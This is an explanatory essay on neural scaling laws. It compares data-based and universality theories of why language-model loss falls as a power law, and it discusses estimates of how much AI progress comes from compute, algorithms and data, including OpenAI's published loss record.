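Scientists have often found a law long before they could explain it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) group scaling laws with Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and write that we still don't know why loss falls as a power law. Boyle's law states that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. It gave later physicists a definite relationship for a theory of molecules to explain. Departures from the law at high pressure then helped to show that molecules take up space and attract one another.

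A scaling law guides research in much the same way. Explaining why so many recipes give a nearly straight line, often with similar slopes, matters more than explaining why one model reached a loss of 1.94. Lu argues that the law carries over between recipes because it describes ratios. It gives the change in loss when compute doubles, rather than a fixed level of performance for each compute budget.

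Regularities can also narrow the search for a mechanism. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a language model's loss typically falls quickly at first, but that the improvement slows abruptly early in training. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like two straight pieces joined at a bend. Scaling up can help by lowering the loss at which the bend occurs or by making the second piece steeper. Researchers can therefore look for the cause of the slowdown within individual training runs, instead of studying only the final losses.

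A regularity is most useful as a baseline when it involves something that people control. Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has only the date as its input. Wright's law instead uses production, and predicts that the cost per unit falls by roughly the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. While production grows exponentially, this means a steady fall in cost over time, as Moore's law predicts for chips. If production slows, cost no longer falls at that steady rate, but Wright's law can still forecast it from the total number of units made, even though it does not fully explain why costs fall.

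A chart of AI progress against the date is like Moore's law. A scaling law relates loss to inputs such as compute, so it is more like Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. With an exponent of 0.154, quadrupling compute every year cuts the loss above the floor by about 19% a year. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the cut would be about 6%. Someone with only the chart against time would see progress slow without knowing why.

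We can try the same approach on "time horizons", a measure from the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it completes half the time. The longest horizons have grown roughly exponentially. Suppose a task is a chain of subtasks, and the model fails each one with probability h. It completes n subtasks with probability (1 − h)^n, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/h. Halving h from 2% to 1% therefore raises the number of subtasks the model can complete half the time from 34 to 69, and exponentially longer horizons mean that h is shrinking exponentially. This may be because h falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, which developers have increased exponentially. That explanation is a guess, but it predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly if growth in the data slows, which a trend based on the date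 alone does not.

Another weakness of trends over time is that investment can make them come true. Slides from a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips (2024) go straight from predictable returns to scale to the implications for infrastructure, with a chart of training compute growing 4 to 5 times a year. If investors expect the trend to continue, they pay for the compute that continues it. But money can't change the loss that a given recipe reaches with a given amount of compute, so this objection doesn't affect predictions, diagnoses or comparisons at a stated budget. It doesn't affect the search for causes either, as long as the law is in terms of compute and not the date.

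Progress would not continue by itself, because someone has to keep producing efficiency gains. Lu calculates how loss would fall over time if the physical resources for training stayed the same every year. With Lu's exponent of 0.063, the loss above the floor would fall over ten years by about 14% if efficiency never improved, 25% if it doubled every two years, and 37% if it doubled every year.

### What a break in the trend can show

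In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity on a fixed set of code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The later rate is surprising because it departs from the earlier trend.

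It doesn't settle the cause, though. gw proposes a mundane explanation, that OpenAI solved its pre-training problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then quickly scaled up with compute it already had. In that case, part of the acceleration was catching up. Plotting the losses against training compute would help test this, because more compute moves a model along the old curve, while a better training method moves it below the curve.

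Researchers can also compare breaks at different laboratories. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, looks at individual companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

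Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale RL explains the later break more simply than the common view that coding agents sped up AI research. If agents had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning models, nostalgebraist argues, one would expect the frontier to have sped up twice, to about four times its original rate. But each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Sparse, noisy data from two companies is far from proof, but the question would not have come up from the industry-wide trend alone.

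### Five conditions for scaling

Making a network bigger is easy to try, yet it took the field a long time to discover that scaling works. Larger networks give steady improvements only if several other things are already in place:

1. The objective must keep rewarding a better model of the data. Next-token prediction does, since the only way to lower the loss is to predict the text better. A classifier can often succeed using a small part of the information in its input.
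2. The data must contain a nearly endless supply of patterns, from common to rare, that a model can learn. If the data are too simple, the model soon has nothing left to learn, and if they are mostly noise, there is little to learn in the first place.
3. The architecture must be able to represent those patterns, and its internal signals must neither explode nor fade away as it gets wider and deeper.
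4. The optimizer must keep reducing the loss without becoming unstable. Plain gradient descent generally fails at this for language models, and reliable scaling came only with Adam and its successors.
5. The infrastructure must keep thousands of chips working together, supply enough data, and help engineers choose settings and catch numerical faults. With the other four largely solved, this is often the hardest part in practice.

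The published laws come from attempts that met these conditions, so they are not evidence that enlarging an arbitrary network will help. Researchers can also change one condition and see whether the line shifts, tilts or breaks. Ramani and Jain changed the optimizer in their simplified network, and Uslu and colleagues changed the mix of particle jets.

Even when all five hold, the clearest laws describe only how model size and the amount of data from a fixed distribution affect loss on that distribution. Better data, more RL and longer reasoning can also improve a model, but the evidence that these gains follow a precise law is much weaker, as the competing equations for RL show.

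A scaling law describes loss on a particular mix of text, so it can't predict the gain from switching to better data. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns a lot about celebrity gossip and forum posts before it learns much advanced mathematics, because the mathematics is so rare. A much smaller model can learn the mathematics from a carefully chosen dataset.

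## What makes loss fall as a power law?

Theories of scaling explain the exponents differently. Most attribute them to the data, which implies that training on different text should change the slope of the line when loss is drawn on a log-log plot. Some newer theories attribute them to features that nearly all language models share, such as the way a model turns scores into probabilities. If the newer theories are right, better data or a better architecture can lower the line but can't make it steeper.

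### Learning the most useful skills first

The simplest data-based theory comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which supposes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a given one or hasn't. Some quanta are useful all the time, such as closing an open bracket, and others almost never, such as knowing a minor poet's birthplace. A well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first.

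Suppose each token requires one skill, and the kth most useful skill is needed for a share c/k^(1+a) of all tokens. Not having the skill adds a fixed penalty, P, to the loss on those tokens. A model that has learned the first n skills still pays for all the others, so its loss above the floor is

P × c × (sum of 1/k^(1+a) over all k above n) ≈ (Pc/a) × n^(−a)

The sum over the remaining skills is also a power law, with an exponent smaller by one. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−a). So a is the same exponent as in the standard equation.

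When data is limited, a model that needs some fixed number of examples to learn a skill learns only the skills common enough to appear that often in D tokens. The rarest of these has n^(1+a) proportional to D, so the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The data exponent b should therefore always be smaller than a. The original 2022 value of a = 0.34 gives b = 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But the refitted constants have b slightly larger than a, which this version of the theory can't produce. *Physics of Skill Learning (2025)* reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It offers a variant in which an adaptive optimizer learns each skill in about the same time, however rare, which makes the two exponents equal.

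In this theory, the smooth loss curve is an average over many sudden improvements. To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to say whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

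The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that seemed to use the same internal mechanisms. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size as a power of 0.083, which implies that group size should fall as a power of 1.08. The uncertainty is more than twice the 0.083 they were trying to confirm, and the result fits a = 0.34, from a law with a floor, at least as well.

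They also found that the loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes, not just one. Either most tokens draw on many skills, or learning is gradual and has no discrete units. The theory also must assume that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution (2024)* derives such a distribution from a model of how data points form clusters, but in that model networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel.

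### Dividing the data into smaller regions

Another data-based theory relies on the geometry of the data rather than a list of skills. Photographs of a face may have a million pixels each, but if only the lighting and the angle of the head change, they vary in just a few independent ways. The photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argue in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a network uses its parameters to divide this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

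If the surface has d dimensions and each region has side s, covering it takes about s^(−d) regions. The number of regions is proportional to N, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation to a smooth function is wrong by an amount proportional to s². The loss near its minimum is proportional to the square of that error, or s⁴, which gives

loss above the floor ∝ N^(−4/d)

With d = 12, halving the side of every region takes 4,096 times as many parameters and cuts the loss 16-fold. According to the theory, power laws can last over so many orders of magnitude because a modest improvement in resolution takes an enormous increase in model size when d is large. The theory also explains why different architectures often have similar exponents, since they are all learning the same surface.

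Sharma and Kaplan tested this theory by training networks to imitate other networks with a known number of inputs. The measured dimension closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. For language models, the 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, which allows loss to fall faster than N^(−4/d) when the data have a simpler structure than a generic function, for example when they split into independent parts. But the test is weak if the exponent can always be larger than predicted. An exponent of 0.34, from a law with a floor, makes the mismatch worse because it implies a dimension of only about 12.

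Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the manifold theory applies only when the resource being increased is the bottleneck, such as the number of parameters when data are plentiful. They call this the resolution-limited regime, and its exponent depends on the data.

The other case is the variance-limited regime. When a small model has far more data than it needs, its loss is already close to the best a model of its size can reach, and the remaining gap comes from chance differences between samples of data. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so the gap shrinks as 1/D whatever the data are like. By a similar argument, widening a network that is already large for its dataset shrinks the remaining gap in proportion to 1/width. The exponent is 1 in both cases, but the loss approaches a plateau set by the resource that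 stays fixed.

The two regimes occur together. In the linear models of *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression (2024)*, the exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space (2025)* reports this combination in models of molecules, with exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concludes that data are the main bottleneck.

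Bahri and colleagues also changed the data. Switching to a different set of images or adding noise to the images strongly affected the resolution-limited exponents, but merging the labels into broader categories did not. A data-based theory predicts this, because merging labels doesn't change the images.

### Why softmax could fix the exponent for time

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that large language models have moved beyond the regime where the data determines the exponents. They borrow the idea of universality from physics, where different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. They propose one mechanism each for training time, width and depth, and all three come from earlier papers by Gore's group at MIT.

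*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gives a mechanism for the power law in training time. A function called softmax turns a language model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. A token gets nearly all the probability only if its score is well above the others, so a model that should be confident has to learn large differences between scores.

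Call the typical size of these differences β, and suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly. Most of the remaining loss then comes from close calls, where the two best scores differ by less than about 1. As β grows, the share of close calls shrinks as 1/β, and so does the loss. The slope of 1/β is proportional to 1/β², and gradient descent moves β at a rate proportional to that slope:

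dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

The solution is β ∝ τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far (S₁ in the law of Tissue and colleagues). The exponent doesn't depend on which skills or patterns the data contain, as long as the right predictions concentrate on a few tokens.

The law holds only while β is already large but still far below its target. When Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to match flat probabilities, its loss fell much faster than a power law. With peaked probabilities, the loss approached a τ^(−1/3) power law, even when they gave the data a different power-law structure.

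Language may only just qualify. Liu and colleagues took the 2022 floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the uncertainty of text. They calculated that the scores need a spread of at least 6.9 for predictions to be that concentrated, and that the peaked regime starts at a spread of about 4.6. That leaves little room for β to be both well above 4.6 and well below 6.9. But the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and many tokens are far more predictable than the average.

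The loss fell at close to the predicted rate in Pythia models of very different sizes, a better fit than this narrow range would suggest. But the spread of the models' scores stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues think the parameters were then improving in direction instead of size, which their derivation doesn't cover.

The schedule experiments described earlier are a bigger problem. Liu and Gore write that, once the coefficient is known, τ predicts the loss under any learning-rate schedule. But Tissue and colleagues needed a second term for the drop in loss when the learning rate falls, and with it, their exponent for the same sum was 0.55. This shows that the exponent depends on what else is in the equation, although a fit to two runs of one model isn't a strong rival estimate.

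### Why loss could fall as 1/width and 1/depth

A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token internally, usually a few thousand at most. Its vocabulary alone is much larger, so the model must represent far more features than it has dimensions. It gives them nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

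*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this interference is why loss depends on width. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so in m dimensions each averages 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions is therefore also about 1/m. The loss due to interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so it falls as 1/width.

They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters during training. With little superposition, a network represented only the most frequent features and ignored the rest. Its loss was the sum of the ignored features' contributions, as in the quantization model, and the exponent depended on how their frequencies fell. With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 whether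 the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight line. It was larger only when frequencies fell faster than about k^(−1.5), where k is a feature's frequency rank. Token frequencies in real text fall more slowly, roughly as 1/k.

The same small network can therefore behave as either theory predicts, depending on how it stores features. Across four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition and a width exponent of 0.91 (standard error 0.04). The wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so this fit doesn't isolate the effect of width.

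For depth, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three ways a model might use its layers:

- Each layer could build more abstract features out of those from the layer before.
- The layers could be small steps along a smooth path, in which case the loss would fall as 1/depth³ once training had converged.
- The layers could all make noisy attempts at much the same correction. Averaging independent errors over ℓ layers reduces the squared error to 1/ℓ of its original size, so the loss would fall as 1/depth.

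In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers made small changes of similar size for 99.6% of tokens. This doesn't look like a hierarchy in which simple tokens are finished early. Changes in neighboring layers also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which doesn't look like a smooth path. A fit to the recovered Chinchilla runs gave a depth exponent of 1.2 (standard error 0.3), far from 3. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same exponent, and they don't know why the layers would average.

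### The one-sixth law

Liu and Gore add the three effects together:

L = E + A₁/τ^(1/3) + A₂/width + A₃/depth

In a typical transformer, N is about 12 × width² × depth. The best shape for a given N comes from minimizing the last two terms, which gives

width/depth = A₂/(2A₃)

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion. Both then grow as N^(1/3), so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If each training step uses new text and the learning rate and batch size stay the same, τ is proportional to D. The result is the standard equation with both exponents fixed:

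L = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

The exponent for compute is ab/(a + b), which is (1/9)/(2/3), or 1/6. The compute-optimal law is

L = E + K/C^(1/6)

and N and D should both grow as C^(1/2), as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute. In a compute-optimal model with the best shape, limited data accounts for half of the loss above the floor, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

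### Tests on three families of models

Liu and Gore fitted these equations to published models, first with the exponents fixed and then, as a check, with them free. Farseer is a large set of training runs from a separate group's study of scaling.

| Models | Data | Excluded from fits | Free exponents (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 13 checkpoints from each of 8 models | First one or two checkpoints; two smallest models in the width and depth fit | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 |
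| Chinchilla | 245 recovered runs | 10 runs with the least data | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 404 runs | 80 runs with the highest loss | Parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents are all near the predicted values, which is impressive for a theory that derives them without using any text data. But some differ from the predictions by more than their stated errors. The Farseer exponent for parameters is more than three standard errors below 1/3, and the Chinchilla exponent for width is about two standard errors below 1.

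The stated errors are also probably too small. Liu and Gore got a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01 from 235 recovered Chinchilla runs, but the earlier study of depth got 0.30 ± 0.01 from about 200 of the same runs. The Pythia fit for width and depth is weaker still, because it estimates three constants from only six models. Liu and Gore call it less conclusive than the fit for time.

The fits deserve some suspicion because they exclude some runs. The theory describes only large, well-trained models, which is a good reason to leave out runs with little training. Liu and Gore also chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest errors in the fitted constants, not the ones that brought the exponents closer to 1/3. But this procedure favors runs the equation already fits well, and for Farseer it removed a fifth of the data.

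The compute law agrees well with both Chinchilla and Farseer, but this is a weak test because similar exponents predict similar losses. Earlier fits to the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of 0.155 and 0.178, on either side of 1/6. After a thousandfold increase in compute, these three exponents would reduce the loss above the floor to 34%, 29% and 32% of its original value. A small change in the fitted floor could hide differences of that size.

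### Why coefficients would matter more

If the exponents are fixed, laboratories can still gain a lot by improving the coefficients. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering K by a quarter reduces loss as much as multiplying compute by (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6. Liu and Gore conclude that researchers should measure how A₁, A₂ and A₃ depend on the data, architecture and optimizer, since every other constant in the theory follows from these three and the link between τ and D.

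The best number of tokens per parameter, for example, is (B/A)³, so lowering B by 10% lowers it by 27%. Their fits give about 21 tokens per parameter for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 for Pythia, though the Pythia figure has a standard error of 38. The ratio of width to depth matters less. They put the best ratio at about 64 for Chinchilla, but anything from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the loss above the floor.

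They expect mixtures of experts and other new architectures to change only the coefficients, as long as the three mechanisms stay in place. That conflicts with Davidson's example, in which the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with scale, though Davidson's numbers were only illustrative. They also argue that the number of optimization steps limits pre-training, not the supply of new text, so developers could reuse a large and varied dataset. Experiments with repeated data support this for a few passes, but further passes help less and less.

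Liu and Gore allow that the exponents could change. If softmax causes the slow τ^(−1/3) decline, an output layer that doesn't choose among the whole vocabulary at once might avoid it. Layers that build on one another instead of averaging might make better use of depth. Either change could move models into a different universality class with steeper power laws.

### Does the contrary evidence apply?

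Most of the experiments that seem to contradict universality, because the optimizer or the data changed an exponent, studied a different kind of learning. Ramani and Jain's simplified network uses squared error and no softmax. It has none of the three mechanisms, so it can't count against them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that theorists like such models because the internal features of an extremely wide network can stay almost frozen during training, which makes the mathematics tractable. This is called lazy learning, and real networks are often far from it. In actual language models, newer optimizers have so far given a constant or shrinking advantage, which fits universality better.

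Bahri and colleagues did use deep networks, but their data-dependent exponents come from image models that either fitted a limited training set completely or were too small to do so. The particle-jet experiment comes closer, since it used transformers and found size exponents well below the 1/2 that Liu and Gore predict. But its models were very small, and the exponents come from a later stage of training on a narrower task.

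The best evidence for universality in large language models is that Hoffmann and colleagues still found size exponents close to 1/2 when they changed the training text. This doesn't establish universality, because the size exponent is 1/2 whenever a and b are equal, whether both are 1/3 or both are 0.2.

Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory are right at different stages of training. They cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues that uses the statistics of natural language to predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. In their account, this exponent applies early in training, when the model's predictions are still fairly flat, and the steeper 1/3 law takes over later, when the predictions become peaked. This is plausible, but it makes universality hard to disprove, because anyone who measures an exponent other than 1/3 can then assign it to the early regime. A fair test requires specifying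 in advance where that regime ends.

### An experiment that could decide

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied data and architecture independently. The researchers gave simplified transformers a list of examples, changing how unevenly the data varied across directions and whether attention used softmax. When the task was to find the one matching example, models with softmax solved it in a single layer, while in models without softmax the exponent relating loss to depth depended on the data. When the models had to average the two closest examples, a harder task, extra layers hardly helped those without softmax. With softmax, the loss above its plateau fell roughly as 1/depth for every kind of data tested.

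This supports the idea that data-based exponents are a feature of nearly linear models. But the main experiments partly build in the 1/depth term. The layers all read the same unchanging examples, and the output averages their separate predictions, so the term follows from algebra as long as the layers' errors stabilize. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/depth scaling when they made the models more realistic.

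A decisive test would train full transformers on artificial text in which the experimenter controls how quickly skills become rarer. The text should keep its next tokens highly predictable, so that the models are in the regime where universality should hold. The quantization model and universality then predict different exponents:

| Skill k needed in proportion to | Parameters, quantization model | Data, quantization model | Parameters and data, universality |
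|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−1.1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| k^(−1.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| k^(−2) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A single dataset may not be enough to tell the theories apart, as the middle row shows. The 500-task experiment by Michaud and colleagues used k^(−1.4), for which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.29, too close to the 1/3 predicted by universality. In the top row, a hundredfold increase in data would cut the loss above the floor to 66% of its original value under the quantization model and to 22% under universality. Artificial text also helps because the experimenter can calculate its true floor. In fits to real text, the floor is a free constant that can hide an error in the exponent.

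The experimenter should also vary width and depth separately, and repeat the runs on text with flatter next-token probabilities but the same skill frequencies. The τ^(−1/3) law should disappear on this text if softmax causes it, and persist if the skill frequencies cause it.

Ramani and Jain propose a similar test for the optimizer: train transformers the size of GPT-2 with AdamW and with Muon, both on ordinary web text and on a version whose variation is spread more evenly. If their simplified model applies to transformers, Muon's advantage should grow with model size on the ordinary text and largely vanish on the modified text. If universality holds, the two optimizers' scaling lines should be parallel on both texts.

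## How much of the progress comes from compute, algorithms and data?

If better recipes change only the coefficients of a scaling law, as Liu and Gore expect, then each improvement has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, at any scale. Most attempts to divide the credit for AI progress have assumed something like this. The assumption matters because researchers can't observe the contribution of algorithms directly. They observe compute and results, and credit algorithms with whatever compute doesn't explain.

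### Effective compute

To divide up the progress, researchers estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new one, as they do when comparing any two recipes. They call this the new model's effective compute. They then divide it by the compute the new model actually used and credit the resulting factor to algorithms or data.

Suppose a model trained with an old recipe has a loss 0.24 nats above the lowest achievable loss, and this gap shrinks as C^−0.154, where C is compute. A new model uses a new recipe and ten times the compute, and its gap is 0.14 nats. With ten times the compute, the old recipe would have reduced the gap only to 0.168 nats. It would have needed 33 times the compute to reach 0.14, so the new recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. Because these factors multiply, people usually compare their logarithms. On that scale, compute accounts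 for 66% of the improvement and the recipe for 34%.

Economists divide economic growth in the same way, crediting technology with the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. In both cases, any error in the other quantities also changes the remainder. If the new model had actually used 20 times the old model's compute instead of ten, its recipe would account for a factor of only 1.7.

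### An efficiency gain that depends on scale

The best-known early estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 results on standard test texs from models built between 2012 and 2023, and fitted one scaling law to all of them, in which each parameter and each token became more effective every year at a constant rate. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did.

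In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this trend. They took the total gain between 2012 and 2023 to be about 22,000-fold. They removed key inventions from small models and found that these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Based on published results, other inventions contributed less than another factor of ten, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

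They found most of the missing factor when they compared architectures at several scales instead of one. Before the transformer was introduced in 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. LSTMs and transformers had different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Many other inventions gave about the same gain at every scale. When they extrapolated to the largest models, they could explain a total gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

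The 2022 correction to the split between parameters and tokens also became more valuable with scale. The refitted 2022 constants show by how much. Suppose the 2020 rule, with its size exponent of 0.73, and the compute-optimal rule agree at some small budget. Above that budget, the 2020 rule builds models that are increasingly too large:

| Budget, relative to the point where the rules agree | Model too large by | Compute multiplier from correcting the split |
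|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.6× | 1.1× |
| 1,000× | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| 1,000,000× | 20× | 16× |

How much the correction helped therefore depends on the training budget. At ten times the starting budget, the benefit would be hard to notice. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly for this reason and partly because finding it took large, expensive training runs.

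Byrnes also uses a thought experiment to show how scale dependence affects estimates of algorithmic progress. In it, transformers' advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Developers switch to transformers in 2018, then spend seven years making them bigger without any new ideas. Ho's method would still count this as an extra tenfold gain from algorithms over those years, or about 39% a year.

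The tenfold gain in this example is real in the sense that an LSTM would need ten times as much compute to keep up. But the gain came from scaling up, and it would have stopped if compute had stopped growing. A forecaster who assumes the 2.8-fold annual gain will continue regardless of compute will therefore overestimate progress if compute levels off. The figure is also too high for small models, which gained much less.

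None of this refutes Liu and Gore, because their exponents apply to transformers trained in the usual way, and the largest scale-dependent gain came from replacing a different architecture.

### Three similar estimates of different things

By 2025, three estimates of how fast algorithms were improving seemed to agree, but Byrnes argues that this is a coincidence because they describe different things. Epoch AI estimated 2.8-fold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. A second paper by Gundlach and colleagues, on the price of AI, found about threefold.

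The paper on prices is about the cost of running a model of a given quality, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks most of the fall in this cost comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small models improve as the best models do. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to use, but developers must first train a large model that has them.

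Amodei's figure covers training, and Byrnes suspects that it counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and falls to 40%. Its engineers then work out how to get back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But if it also measures its growth in compute by assuming that the new chips run at 60%, it counts the same improvement twice. Improvements of this kind are also limited, since no company can use more than 100% of its chips' capacity.

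Byrnes's own estimate is much lower. He puts improvements to the learning algorithm itself since 2018, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Mixtures of experts contribute a factor of two or three. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, including a new way of encoding word order and a better learning-rate schedule, together contribute a factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes allows another factor of two for tricks they didn't cover. His total excludes the methods that let models read very long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.

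Byrnes made this estimate as an outsider with no experience of training language models. He first put the figure between three and five, then raised it to ten after readers pointed out omissions. The estimate also can't include anything the laboratories have kept secret.

A small open project gives a rough check. In early 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold reduction, and a halving time of nine months. Byrnes suggests the following split:

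| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the account is possible. Nanochat's halving time is nearly the same as the one Ho and colleagues found, but it includes the effect of cheaper hardware and is based on benchmark scores instead of loss, so the two may have different causes.

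### Better data can look like a better algorithm

Data is the largest factor in Byrnes's split. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a carefully filtered collection of educational pages, which is much closer to the knowledge and reasoning that the tests cover. Byrnes draws here on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge.

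Suppose a model is trained on a trillion tokens, 1% of which are mathematics. A new version has the same size, architecture, optimizer and compute, but 10% of its tokens are mathematics. Assume for simplicity that only mathematical text helps with mathematics. The new model then has ten times as much relevant data, so with the refitted 2022 exponent of 0.366, its data penalty on a mathematics test falls by 57%. Its data penalty on everything else rises by only 3.5%, because the other text shrinks from 99% of the total to 90%.

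The measured change in effective compute depends on the choice of test, even when the accounting is correct. Someone who compares the two versions on mathematics will find a large gain, and may well credit it to algorithms, but will find a slight decline on celebrity gossip.

Finding good data is useful and takes ingenuity, so there is a case for calling the resulting gains algorithmic progress. However, gains from changing the data mix can't continue for long. If the share of mathematics rises from 1% to 10%, it can rise by the same factor only once more, to 100%. After that, developers need new text, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts. Data gains therefore depend on a supply that people have to pay for, unlike gains from a better optimizer.

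Patel and Han also credit data with most of the progress in pre-training, but their benchmarks, like nanochat's tests, measured performance on tasks rather than loss. Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark results and practical uses more than loss, which is a reason to look at a long record of loss on one fixed text.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published such a record in November 2026. It gives the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of the company's own code that was held out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the record took some thought because it shows competitors where the company stands.

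The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the post. The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
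| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94, mostly because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two numbers can't be compared.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then stayed about the same through GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's products improved greatly in the meantime, but through reasoning and RL, which this loss doesn't measure.

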